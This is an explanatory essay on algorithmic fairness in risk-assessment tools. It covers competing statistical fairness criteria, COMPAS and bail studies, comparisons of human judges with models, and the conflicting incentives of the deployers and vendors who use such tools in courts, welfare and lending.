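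Demographic parity, another fairness measure, requires a tool to flag the same share of each group. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), earlier work shows that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker substitute for calibration that is compatible with equal error rates in non-trivial cases, but a score that satisfies both will generally not be calibrated.

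### What the theorems leave open

A vendor cannot use these results to excuse every disparity. Suppose flags in group A were right only 60% of the time, with the base rate and FNR unchanged. The group's false positive rate would then be 47%. The difference in base rates accounts for the increase from 13% to 30%, but the other 17 points come from less reliable flags in group A, which the vendor may be able to improve.

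Critics cannot infer injustice from unequal error rates alone. A good risk score for heart disease will wrongly flag a larger share of healthy seventy-year-olds than of healthy thirty-year-olds, because age raises the risk. The comparison with crime is imperfect, since re-arrest rates partly reflect where police look. But that is a reason to doubt the base rates, which the theorems take as given.

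### The case for one threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel think that courts and lenders should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone, rather than try to equalise error rates. For example, if a society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, it should detain anyone whose risk of committing one is at least 25%.

Corbett-Davies and Goel used the Broward data to test what equalising false positive rates would involve. About 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were re-arrested for a violent offence, so a single 25% risk threshold produced a higher false positive rate for Black defendants. The least harmful way to equalise the rates was to use thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper swaps these two numbers, contradicting its own explanation that white defendants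 would face the stricter rule.) A white defendant with a 20% risk would then go to jail while a Black defendant with a 30% risk went home. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this could hurt both groups, since Black communities would suffer much of the extra violence.

They also point out that a false positive rate can fall without anyone being treated better. Suppose 500 defendants in a group would not reoffend, and a court detains 100 of them, a false positive rate of 20%. The police then start arresting people in that group for minor drug offences, and the court releases all 500 of the new defendants, none of whom would reoffend. The rate falls to 100 / 1,000, or 10%, only because 500 more people have been arrested.

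A vendor can lower a group's false positive rate by making its tool less accurate for that group. When Corbett-Davies and Goel discarded information that separated high-risk from low-risk Black defendants, more of their scores moved towards the group's average, which was below the threshold. The two groups' false positive rates became equal once the AUC for Black defendants fell from 0.76 to 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than chance. By then, which Black defendants stayed in jail depended mostly on luck rather than on how dangerous they were.

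Calibration has a similar weakness, as the example of thin credit files showed. A bank that wants to avoid Black customers could exploit it by scoring applicants on postcode alone. If Black and white applicants in the same postcode default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank will refuse reliable Black applicants who live in risky areas.

This is a strong argument against making equal error rates a target. The argument for a single threshold is weaker because it depends on the risk estimates being right and on mistakes being equally harmful whoever the defendant is. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that neither condition always holds. They used violent re-arrests partly because arrest data for minor crimes are less reliable, and they acknowledge that different thresholds might be justified if detention did more social harm when the defendant was Black.

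### Coins, rooms and rabies shots

The philosopher Brian Hedden defends calibration with a thought experiment in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. The algorithm does not seem to treat anyone unfairly because of their room.

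Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict, ten people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30% in A and 40% in B, and the false negative rate is 10% in A and 40% in B. A prediction of heads is right 75% of the time in A and 60% in B. The rates differ because the coins in B are closer to 50–50 and so harder to predict. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, only calibration within groups holds.

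If Hedden is right, unequal error rates do not by themselves make COMPAS unfair. But his example also suggests that fairness does not require equal predictive value, the measure Northpointe relied on. Researchers who defended COMPAS because people with the same score reoffended at similar rates in both groups had a stronger argument.

Hedden acknowledges that people do not get their race or criminal record by lottery. Hertweck (2023), summarising the reply *People are not coins*, defends the view that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. The coin example refutes the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but it doesn't show whether equal error rates matter when the groups have a history of unequal treatment.

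Hellman (2020), a law professor, argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that error rates matter because predictive value is about what to believe, while fairness is usually about what to do. In one of her examples, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby who was in a house with a bat. The doctor thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies, but the disease is fatal if it is not treated early. Similarly, a juror who is 75% sure that a man punched someone should find him liable in a civil case and acquit him in a criminal one. In both examples, the right action depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

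Hellman therefore proposes comparing the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In Broward this was about 1.6 for Black defendants (45 / 28) and 0.5 for white defendants (23 / 48). The tool's errors leaned towards detaining Black defendants and releasing white ones. She treats this difference as a reason to suspect biased data or a tool that compounds an earlier injustice, not as proof of unfairness. She would prefer to address it by making the tool more accurate, if necessary by letting it use race to decide which other facts are predictive. Unstable housing, for instance, might predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people.

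In the earlier example, the ratio also differs between groups A and B, at 1 in one and 0.43 in the other, purely because of their base rates. So an unequal ratio may only show that the base rates differ, and someone still has to find out why. Hedden and Hellman disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both accept that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness but do not prove it.

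### Is the algorithm the right thing to measure?

Narayanan thinks this debate mostly asks the wrong question, because fairness is a property of the whole decision system, including the officials who use a score, the rules they follow and the society around them. He considers it a category error to call an algorithm fair or unfair on its own.

A study of Kentucky by Megan Stevenson found that introducing risk assessments benefited white defendants more than Black ones. Within any one county, the two groups saw similar increases in release, but judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Checking the scores for bias would not reveal this. Suppose a rural county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and an urban county has 500 of each. If release rises by 20 percentage points in the rural county and 5 in the urban one,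 it rises by about 15 points for white defendants overall and 7.5 for Black defendants.

Comparing release rates by race revealed the disparity, and comparing them within counties showed where it came from. The example is a good argument for measuring decisions as well as scores, but it does not make group statistics less useful.

Simple statistics can reveal some faults in the algorithm itself. In Broward, fewer than 50% of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score, so the tool overstated women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it. The hospital tool that predicted cost had a similar fault, which researchers found by comparing the health of Black and White patients with the same score. Narayanan agrees that companies and governments have sometimes fixed discriminatory algorithms after public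 pressure, though he thinks such cases are few.

He also calls error rates meaningful, as long as people use them to look for problems and never as a constraint that a model must satisfy. Corbett-Davies and Goel's experiment with degraded scores supports this view, since a vendor required to equalise false positive rates could comply by predicting badly.

Other objections don't depend on comparing groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative complaints, about how one person or group fares relative to another, from non-comparative ones, about what a person is owed regardless of how others fare. Narayanan cites a survey by Stevenson and Sandra Mayson that asked people to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of a crime. The answers implied that even a short detention is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious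 crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify people whose risk is that high. If they are right, a 25% threshold is far too low for everyone, even if error rates are equal across groups.

Even when a disparity is clear, it may not be clear what to do about it. In 2016, Amazon offered free same-day delivery only in certain areas, and an investigation found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in those areas. Amazon said it had chosen them based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan argues that how far a company should go to offset the effects of past segregation is a question for democratic politics, and that no fairness formula can answer it.

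Group statistics can also mislead if the recorded outcomes are wrong. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues that adjusted hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then seemed to show parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they used data from audit studies, which test how employers treat comparable applicants from different groups.

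Because the measures conflict, a vendor that reports only one can choose the one that makes its tool look fairest. ProPublica published the four counts behind its error rates for each group, so readers could calculate the other measures, including the one Northpointe preferred.

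## Do people decide more fairly without the tools?

A court that finds a fault in its risk tool still has to decide whether its judges would do better without it. Defenders of the tools say that unaided judges have a poor record, and a good deal of evidence supports this claim.

*Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) collects much of this evidence. In the late 1970s, judges in Essex County, New Jersey, wrote down how likely they thought each of 960 defendants was to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between their predictions and what the defendants had done was about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one. In New York City, where defendants are assigned to judges more or less at random, the most lenient fifth of judges have a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. Louisiana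 judges give sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team loses a game it was expected to win, and the effect is larger for judges who studied there.

There is also direct evidence of racial bias. If judges held everyone to the same standard, the Black and white defendants they only just decided to release would be re-arrested equally often. A 2018 study by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang found that, in this borderline group, Black defendants were re-arrested less often, which suggests that judges had held them to a stricter standard. Parole boards seem to do better, since studies of them do not consistently find substantial discrimination.

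None of this proves that a tool predicts better. In an experiment by Dressel and Farid, 400 people recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of defendants and guessed who would reoffend. They were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The algorithms' advantage was largest when participants did not learn after each guess whether they had been right, and judges rarely get such quick feedback.

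The defenders' other argument is that a model is easier to test and correct than a person. Joan's bank can run her application through its model again with one missed payment instead of two, or with a different postcode, and see exactly what changes. It can do this for every applicant it has had. A loan officer who sees Joan's file twice will remember it, and may not know why he refused her the first time. If the bank finds a fault in the model, it can change it everywhere at once. Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude that "it is easier to improve fragile algorithms than fallible decision-makers."

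They accept, however, that many tools in criminal justice have failed, that some predicted no better than the judges they were meant to help, and that some were discriminatory. They blame "shoddy construction" and weak regulation of the people who build and buy the tools. Their argument is therefore about what a well-made and well-regulated tool could do. Outsiders cannot test a model that its vendor keeps secret, and an organization that profits from a fault in its tool may not fix it.

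### How much of the gap is the judge's doing?

A difference in how often judges release Black and white defendants could come from unequal treatment or from differences in risk. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) found a way to separate the two. They started from 1,458,056 arraignments in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. In the cases they analysed, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants.

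The intended comparison was between defendants with the same "misconduct potential", meaning that either all of them would miss court or be re-arrested if released, or none would. Nobody knows this about a defendant who stayed in jail. But because cases reach judges almost at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, and the cases of strict and lenient judges together show what the whole mix is like.

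Suppose that some judges release 70% of white defendants, and 20% of those released commit misconduct. The misconduct rate is 22% for judges who release 80% and 24% for judges who release 90%. Extending a straight line through these points gives 26% at a release rate of 100%, so about 260 of every 1,000 white defendants would commit misconduct if all were released.

Now take a judge who releases 800 of 1,000, of whom 176 (22%) commit misconduct. That judge has released 176 of the 260 risky defendants, or 68%, and 624 of the 740 safe ones, or 84%. The researchers can calculate the same two rates for Black defendants and compare like with like. Their overall measure is an average of the two gaps:

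disparity = (gap among safe defendants) × (1 − μ) + (gap among risky defendants) × μ

Here μ is the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released.

By their most conservative estimate, 4.2 of the 6.8 points, or 62%, remained when comparing defendants with the same misconduct potential. Differences in risk accounted for the other 2.6 points. The decisions of 87% of judges showed at least some disparity. It was larger among stricter judges, those who saw fewer Black defendants, and those who were not new to the job. Adjusting for the charge and the criminal record reduced the 4.2 points by only 0.7.

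The estimate depends on extending the line to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone, though the result held up when the researchers extended it in other ways. It also uses re-arrest to measure risk without correcting for bias in policing, so any such bias counts as a difference in risk. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge this and present their figure as the part of the bias that arises in the courtroom.

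These judges usually had a release recommendation from a six-item checklist that a local nonprofit had drawn up. Most comparisons of "human" and "machine" decisions in New York therefore compare a judge who has a crude tool with a better tool without a judge.

Human decisions can also be made fairer, at least in simulation. Arnold and colleagues simulated release quotas for each race, set from their own estimates. Applying the quotas to the most discriminatory judges cut the average disparity by 36%, and applying them to all judges nearly removed it. An American court seems very unlikely to impose such quotas, but the simulation suggests that measuring disparities in judges' decisions is worthwhile whether or not they have a tool.

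### Replacing the judge in a simulation

The best-known evidence that a model could do better also comes from New York. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on past cases to predict what a defendant would do if released, then compared its ranking of defendants with the judges' decisions.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) reports that the judges made mistakes in both directions. A very large share of defendants posed almost no risk, yet judges jailed about 10% of them. Judges also released nearly half of the defendants whose predicted risk of failure was as high as 80%.

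Selective labels are an obvious problem for this comparison, since nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues got round part of the problem by using the differences in leniency between judges. Here is how it works with two judges who each see 100 similar defendants:

| | Released | Failed after release |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 14 |
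| Lenient judge's 90, minus the 10 whom the model ranks as riskiest | 80 | 11 |

In the last row, the model starts with the 90 people whom the lenient judge released and jails ten of them. Suppose seven of those ten did fail. The model then ends up with as many people in jail as the strict judge and three fewer failures. Every outcome in the calculation is known, because the model only jails people whom a judge had released.

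This method cannot show what would happen if the model released people whom even lenient judges jail. To simulate a citywide policy, the researchers had to estimate those outcomes from released defendants with similar records. In one such simulation, using the model cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, the only risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The researchers also found that the model could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

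The simulation has some large gaps, though a gain of 42% leaves plenty of room for error. The model used only the file, while judges also hear the lawyers and see who comes to court to support the defendant. Some of the low-risk people they jailed may therefore have been riskier than their records indicated. Judges may also care about things the model was not predicting. In Virginia, for instance, judges tended to be lenient with young defendants, who score as high risk, because they thought them less to blame.

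Kleinberg and colleagues tried to allow for such goals by checking violent crime and racial disparities separately. A later study by Ashesh Rambachan addressed the objection more directly, using 758,027 pretrial decisions from New York City. He found that the decisions of at least 32% of the city's judges were "inconsistent with expected utility maximization", according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Roughly, this means that if these judges were reading the recorded facts correctly, no consistent view of how bad it is to jail someone, or to have someone miss court, would explain their choices. This is strong evidence that about a third of the judges make mistakes. The others may make mistakes too, but their decisions could also reflect different priorities.

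The biggest omission is that in the simulation, nobody can ignore the model.

### The same test for an algorithm

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) applied their test for judges to a machine learning model they built from New York data. The model did not use race or ethnicity as inputs. They set it to recommend release for 73% of defendants, the same share that judges released. It recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same misconduct potential. This difference accounted for 77% of the racial gap in its recommendations. A simpler model, based on a widely used pretrial tool, did about as badly.

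The model's disparity of eight points is nearly twice the 4.2 that the researchers found for judges. The figures come from separate papers, so the ratio is only rough, but it suggests that a more accurate tool isn't necessarily fairer. Most of the model's disparity was among people who would have missed court or been re-arrested. White defendants in that group were more likely to be treated as safe to release.

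The result does not contradict the simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, who looked mainly at who ended up in jail, because a tool can greatly reduce the harm to a group without treating it equally. Suppose a city jails 300 of every 1,000 Black defendants and 230 of every 1,000 white defendants, and a new tool lowers these numbers to 180 and 110. Both groups are much better off, but the gap is still 70, and Black defendants are now 1.6 times as likely to go to jail as white defendants, up from 1.3 times.

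In a later paper, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, worked out where the disparity in such models comes from and how to remove it. For models that add up weighted inputs, which include the most common pretrial tools, the calculation is simple:

disparity in scores = sum, over all inputs, of (gap in the input between equally risky people) × (weight of the input)

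Suppose that among people who would behave identically after release, Black defendants have on average half a conviction more on their records because police and prosecutors treated them more harshly. If each conviction adds four points to the score, they score on average two points higher for the same behaviour. The correction subtracts half a conviction from every Black defendant's record before anyone fits the model, and makes a similar adjustment to each of the other inputs.

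In the New York data, a conventional model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points, or 8%, higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The corrected model removed this difference and also reduced the average squared error by 12.1%. It was more accurate because it corrected for selective labels, whereas the conventional model was trained only on defendants whom judges chose to release.

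This is close to the best example the defenders could have of a fault that someone can measure and then remove. But the correction uses each defendant's race, and Arnold and colleagues say its legal status in the US is unclear. A court that adopts it risks a claim that it treats people differently because of their race. Without the correction, the court could face a claim of disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice burdens one group without enough justification.

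### What would a better tool be worth?

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan tried to put a value on tools in four fields, using a standard measure from public finance, the marginal value of public funds:

value = (benefit to the people affected) / (cost to the government − savings to the government)

Economists call the value infinite when a tool benefits the public and saves the government more money than it costs. All four tools had infinite values.

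For New York, the calculation starts with 20,000 arraignments a year, half of which end in detention. Based on the simulation, a model could cut detention by about 40%. The researchers assumed that judges who only see the model's advice would achieve a quarter of that reduction, or 1,000 fewer detentions. An average stay of 115 days at 1,500 dollars a day costs 172,500 dollars. The researchers counted only 20% of this as savings, or 34,500 dollars, because a jail with one fewer prisoner still pays most of its staff. The total saving would be 34.5 million dollars a year, compared with about 4 million to build the tool. Each person who avoids jail also gains freedom and earnings worth about 3,200 dollars.

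The word "infinite" makes the result sound more certain than it is. The result's sign depends on how many jail stays the tool prevents, and on these figures, preventing about 116 a year would cover the tool's cost. A city the size of New York could easily prevent that many, but a small town that had to pay for its own tool might never do so. The tool would save nothing in a place of any size if judges ignored it.

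Two of the other estimates also infer practical benefits from a model's predictions. A model that chose which workplaces to inspect could prevent at least 15,934 serious injuries, and one that chose which emergency patients to test for heart attacks could save Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, $4.8 billion a year. The Medicare figure also depends on doctors adopting a stricter standard for when a test is worth its cost. Only the fourth estimate, on placing college students in courses, comes from a randomised trial of a tool in use.

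Ludwig and colleagues argue for more development and testing of these tools, and do not think governments should start scaling them up based on the numbers. They chose examples of carefully built tools, and warn that poorly designed ones can be disastrous. They also do not claim that algorithms are better on average, because about 15% of the 130 conventional policies in a public library of such estimates have infinite values too.

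### What judges did with the advice

Kentucky is the most instructive test of what happens after courts adopt risk assessment tools. A law that took effect in 2011 required judges to consider a risk assessment when they set bail. Stevenson complained in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* that before then there was "virtually no evidence" on how such tools affected jailing, crime or racial gaps, because most research was about what ought to happen.

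In the months after the change, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), and by more for those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Detention fell only slightly, according to an opinion article in The Hill, and that drop also faded. The smaller effect on detention makes sense, because some of the people who no longer had to post bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

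In 2013, Kentucky replaced its tool with one from the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures. Ludwig and colleagues, citing Stevenson, say that judges seem not to have responded to the switch at all. A better model is of little use if judges have stopped paying attention to the scores. The advice attached to a score may matter more. Ludwig and colleagues also cite an estimate that the recommendations given to the state's judges raised release rates by 15 percentage points.

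The reform favoured white defendants mainly because judges in mostly white counties adopted it more. Any new bail guideline could have had the same effect, whether or not it used machine learning. To prevent this, a state would have had to monitor release rates in each county and press reluctant courts to change.

Other places had different results. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stress that the tools' effects depend on how judges use them. Virginia gave judges a risk score for sentencing, and they often overrode it. Researchers detected no overall change in crime or in the use of jail. Detention fell sharply in New Jersey after the state adopted a tool, but the state had also rewritten its bail law and largely stopped using cash bail, so the tool can account for only part of the drop. Detention rose in Lucas County, Ohio, after the county adopted a tool.

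New York eventually began using a successor to the simulated model in its courtrooms. The University of Chicago Crime Lab, which Ludwig directs, helped build it using data from more than 1.6 million arrests. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial*, the old tool asked defendants whether they expected anyone to come to their arraignment, but the data showed that their answers had no predictive value.

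On recent data, the old tool would have recommended release for 31.7% of Black defendants and 41.1% of white defendants. The new tool recommended it for 83.9% and 83.5%, nearly closing the 9.4-point gap. The change was partly a policy choice, since the designers set the new tool to recommend release for as many people as possible without raising the failure rate. These figures describe recommendations, not actual releases. When Ludwig and colleagues published them in 2024, the new tool had been in use since 2019, but its formal evaluation was still unfinished.

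### When gaps narrowed and when they grew

The college trial is the clearest case of a tool that helped on both counts. Seven colleges had been using a placement test to decide which new students had to take remedial courses, which cost money and earn no credit towards a degree. The researchers randomly assigned some students to be placed by an algorithm that also used other facts about their academic background. Placement in college-level courses rose by 2.6 percentage points in mathematics and 13.6 in English. Pass rates did not fall, and the differences between racial and ethnic groups narrowed.

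Here the tool replaced a cruder rule that had held back students who were ready, and a mistake in the student's favour did little harm. The college could also see fairly soon whether students passed, which is close to what it wanted to know.

Child protection is a harder setting, because an investigation can hurt a family and a child can die if a case is missed. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (2023), Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills randomised whether the workers who decide which reports to investigate could see a tool's risk score. When workers could see the score, fewer children went to hospital with injuries, and racial disparities in families' contact with the agency shrank. The trial supports showing workers the score, but it did not test replacing their decisions with it.

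In mortgage lending, better prediction seems to have the opposite effect. *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), by Andreas Fuster and colleagues, used US mortgage data to compare a traditional default model with a machine learning one. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the new model. In a simulated market where lenders set interest rates from its predictions, rates became more unequal both between groups and within them. This was mainly because the model was more flexible, and only slightly because a borrower's race could be inferred from other data.

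This can happen without any error. Suppose a lender's old model gives everyone in two equally large groups a 15% risk of default. A better model separates borrowers with a 10% risk from those with a 20% risk. If 70% of group A and 30% of group B are in the safer category, the average estimate falls to 13% for A and rises to 17% for B. Group B now pays more on average, although its safer members pay less than before. Whether that is unfair depends largely on why more of group B is at higher risk, and the lender cannot determine that from its data.

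Unlike the college, the lender was replacing a model that already treated individuals alike. It used the extra precision to charge some of them more, while the college used it to admit more students. This difference in purpose seems to explain more of the results than the type of software does. In Kentucky, the results depended mainly on which judges were willing to follow the advice.

A tool can also be less biased than the people it learned from, but only if they were inconsistent. Bo Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* explains why with a mathematical model and tests it in a hiring experiment at a large company. If biased managers sometimes hire people from a group they dislike, perhaps because they are in a good mood that day, the records will show how well those people did, and an algorithm can learn that the managers were wrong. If the managers never hire anyone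 from the group, there are no such records to learn from. The stronger the bias, the less inconsistency the algorithm needs. Cowgill expects such tools to reduce bias more often than they remove it, because the conditions for removing it completely are extreme.

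## When do the interests of those who deploy a tool and those it judges diverge?

The college in the placement trial wanted its students to pass, so it used better predictions in their favour. Joan's bank wants its money back and has no particular reason to care whether she can reach her clients. Economists study such situations as principal-agent problems, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act on its behalf. The agent has its own aims, and the principal cannot see enough of the agent's work to correct it. For example, a car owner who pays a mechanic for six hours of work can tell whether the car starts, but usually can't tell whether the job needed six hours.

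### Whose agent is a bank?

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that the organisations that design, buy and use these tools are agents of the public, and often poor ones. This is easy to accept for a welfare agency, which uses powers the public gave it, but less obvious for a lender or an employer. Cofone and Strandburg argue that discrimination and consumer protection laws already give such firms duties to the public, and that this makes them its agents as far as those duties go, though they acknowledge that people disagree about how far that is. Someone who rejects the label for private firms can still accept most of what follows, which mainly requires that deployers don't bear the full consequences of their mistakes and that outsiders can't easily see those mistakes.

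Under those conditions, a deployer gains by choosing a cheap target over a good one. The hospital tool, for example, used cost data that insurers already had, and this harmed Black patients. A deployer or vendor also has reason to spend too little on quality that nobody can observe, especially for small groups. Cofone and Strandburg describe a tool that is correct for 97% of one group and 65% of another. If the second group makes up 22% of the people scored, overall accuracy is still 90%, and improving the tool for that group may cost the vendor more than it earns.

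Some organisations automate decisions to take self-interested or prejudiced people out of the process. Cofone and Strandburg reply that this only moves discretion to the people who design or procure the tool. Amazon, for instance, trained a hiring program on its own past hiring, which had favoured men, and the program put women at a disadvantage. Defenders of such tools point out that replacing many small biased choices with one large one makes the bias easier to find and correct, but somebody must have a reason to look for it.

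The deployer and the decision subject can also have the same interests and still harm everyone else. Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Evaluation*, therefore add society as a third player. Their example is a university that inflates its grades. Students like high grades, instructors get better teaching evaluations and alumni may donate more, but the grades no longer show who learned the material. Similarly, a lender that can profit from very risky loans, as some did before the subprime mortgage crisis, will approve people who are likely to default, and few of those borrowers object when they receive the money.

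### Who pays for each mistake

A short calculation shows how far the best decision for a deployer can be from the best decision for everyone. Let p be the probability that a person has committed fraud. Let cFP be the cost of a false positive (accusing an innocent person) and cFN the cost of a false negative (missing a fraud). Assume correct decisions cost nothing.

Flagging the person costs (1 − p) × cFP on average, and not flagging costs p × cFN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

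p × cFN > (1 − p) × cFP

Collecting the terms with p on one side gives p × (cFP + cFN) > cFP, so the cheapest rule is to flag when

p > cFP / (cFP + cFN)

For Joan's bank, the formula gives 1,000 / (1,000 + 3,000), the same 25% threshold as before.

Suppose a welfare agency uses a tool to look for fraud. A missed fraud costs the agency $100. A false accusation costs it $5 in staff time, but costs the family $400 in lost benefits, late fees and unpaid days off work to appeal. If the agency counts only its own costs, it should accuse a family when the probability of fraud is above 5/105, or about 5%. If it also counts the family's costs, that threshold rises to 405/505, or about 80%.

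Suppose the agency scores 1,000 families and the scores are exactly right. Of these families, 900 have a 2% risk, 80 have a 25% risk and 20 have a 90% risk.

| | Threshold of 5% | Threshold of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Families flagged | 100 | 20 |
| Innocent families accused | 62 | 2 |
| Frauds missed | 18 | 38 |
| Cost to the agency | $2,110 | $3,810 |
| Cost to innocent families | $24,800 | $800 |

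The lower threshold saves the agency 1,700 dollars and costs innocent families 24,000 dollars. This can happen even if the data is unbiased and nobody at the agency dislikes the families. Better predictions would help only if they moved the estimated probabilities for the 80 families in the middle closer to 0% or 100%.

The 80% figure depends on debatable choices. It gives a dollar the same weight for a poor family as for the agency, although losing it probably hurts the family more. It also leaves out deterrence, since more people might cheat if the agency seldom accused anyone. What the agency does to the people it flags may matter more than either choice. If a flag led only to a phone call that cost an innocent family 10 dollars, the threshold based on everyone's costs would be 15 / 115, or about 13%. If the agency had to pay 400 dollars to every family it wrongly accused, its own threshold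 would rise to 80%.

Blame also affects the threshold. Cofone and Strandburg point out that officials may worry more about releasing a defendant who reoffends than about detaining many people unnecessarily, because the first mistake is more visible. If bad publicity added 1,000 dollars to the agency's cost for each missed fraud, its threshold would drop to 5 / 1,105, or about 0.5%, and it would flag all 1,000 families. Complaints can have the opposite effect, because an agency that expects many appeals has a reason to approve people who do not qualify. Cofone and Strandburg argue that people with money and influence will complain more effectively, so tools used mainly on poorer people would go uncorrected for longer. This is plausible, but they do not measure it.

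*Unpacking the Black Box* quantifies such a conflict between a hypothetical lender and regulator. The paper uses real credit records from over 200,000 borrowers to build a scoring model with more than 500 features. Without constraints, the lender would approve non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more often than minority applicants. The regulator could not read the whole model, but it could check how the model used the features most closely related to group differences. When the lender had to choose a model that passed this check, the gap fell almost to zero, and the scores still predicted default well. If real lenders are similar, some disparities persist because nobody has asked lenders to remove them, even though lenders could do so and still predict default well.

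### What the vendor sells

The vendor sells the tool to the deployer, so it has even less reason than the deployer to care about the people the tool judges. The vendor earns money when the deployer signs or renews a contract, whether or not the tool makes good decisions.

Part of what a vendor sells is a claim of accuracy that buyers often can't check. Cofone and Strandburg compare decision tools to what economists call credence goods, whose quality buyers have trouble judging even after using them. Joan's bank sees the 60 borrowers who default after the tool clears them, but it never learns that 110 of the applicants it refused would have repaid. A vendor that wants fewer complaints could make the tool stricter, so that it flags 120 more people, only 20 of whom would default. The default rate among the bank's borrowers then drops from 7.5% to 5.9%, which looks like an improvement. But the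 bank's profit falls from 560,000 to 520,000 dollars, and the bank can't easily tell that the tool is the reason, because it doesn't know what the refused applicants would have done. The vendor's incentives then hurt its own customer as well as the 100 additional people refused who would have repaid.

A vendor can also promote a tool by promising savings. A welfare agency notices at once if it needs fewer caseworkers or pays fewer claims, while the harm from wrongful refusals comes later and falls mostly on other people's budgets. The buyer may value the legal cover too, even if the score predicts nothing, because an official who refuses an applicant can point to the score instead of having to defend her own judgement.

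Vendors also have a reason to build in their customers' preferences. A deployer that would rather approve fewer people will look for a tool that tends to refuse. Cofone and Strandburg see the same pattern in predictive policing, where a department will complain if the software misses a crime but not if it sends officers to a quiet street. They cite a finding that between 99.4% and 99.9% of PredPol's predictions, depending on the type of crime, were false alarms. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because crime in any one small area on a given day is so rare that even a good forecast would produce mostly false alarms. The stronger point is that the residents of the quiet street have no say in whether the department renews the contract.

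None of this shows how often vendors act on these incentives. The hospital tool's vendor helped the researchers find a better target, but it had little obvious reason to look for the fault before they contacted it.

### Why not leave it to the market?

A lender loses interest payments when it refuses good borrowers and capital when it accepts bad ones, and a competitor with a more accurate tool can take its best customers. Refusing applicants out of prejudice also costs it money. Suppose a bank refuses 500 applicants from a group its managers dislike, each with a 20% risk of default. If the bank earns 1,000 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 3,000 dollars on a default, an average loan to these applicants would earn 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 3,000 = 200 dollars. The bank therefore gives up 100,000 dollars that a rival can collect.

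This is a serious reply, and Cofone and Strandburg accept that markets reward good tools to some extent. The reply is strongest when the deployer can see its mistakes and the people it turns away can go elsewhere. Lending to people with full credit files probably comes fairly close to meeting both conditions, since other banks can recognise a good borrower whom one has refused.

Competition is a poor remedy for prejudice when wrongly rejecting people does the deployer little harm. Suppose 1,000 people apply for ten jobs and 200 of them would do the work well. A screening tool that wrongly rejects 150 of the 200 still leaves 50 good candidates. The employer loses very little, even if most of the 150 are women, so competition won't remove the prejudice. The employer does have a reason to avoid the opposite mistake, because each unsuitable candidate who gets through wastes an interview.

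Some decision subjects can't turn to another decision-maker. A welfare claimant can't apply to a rival agency, and a defendant can't choose another court. In lending, Joan can apply to a rival bank, but that helps her only if the bank judges her differently. If every bank in her region buys the same score, they may all give her the same answer.

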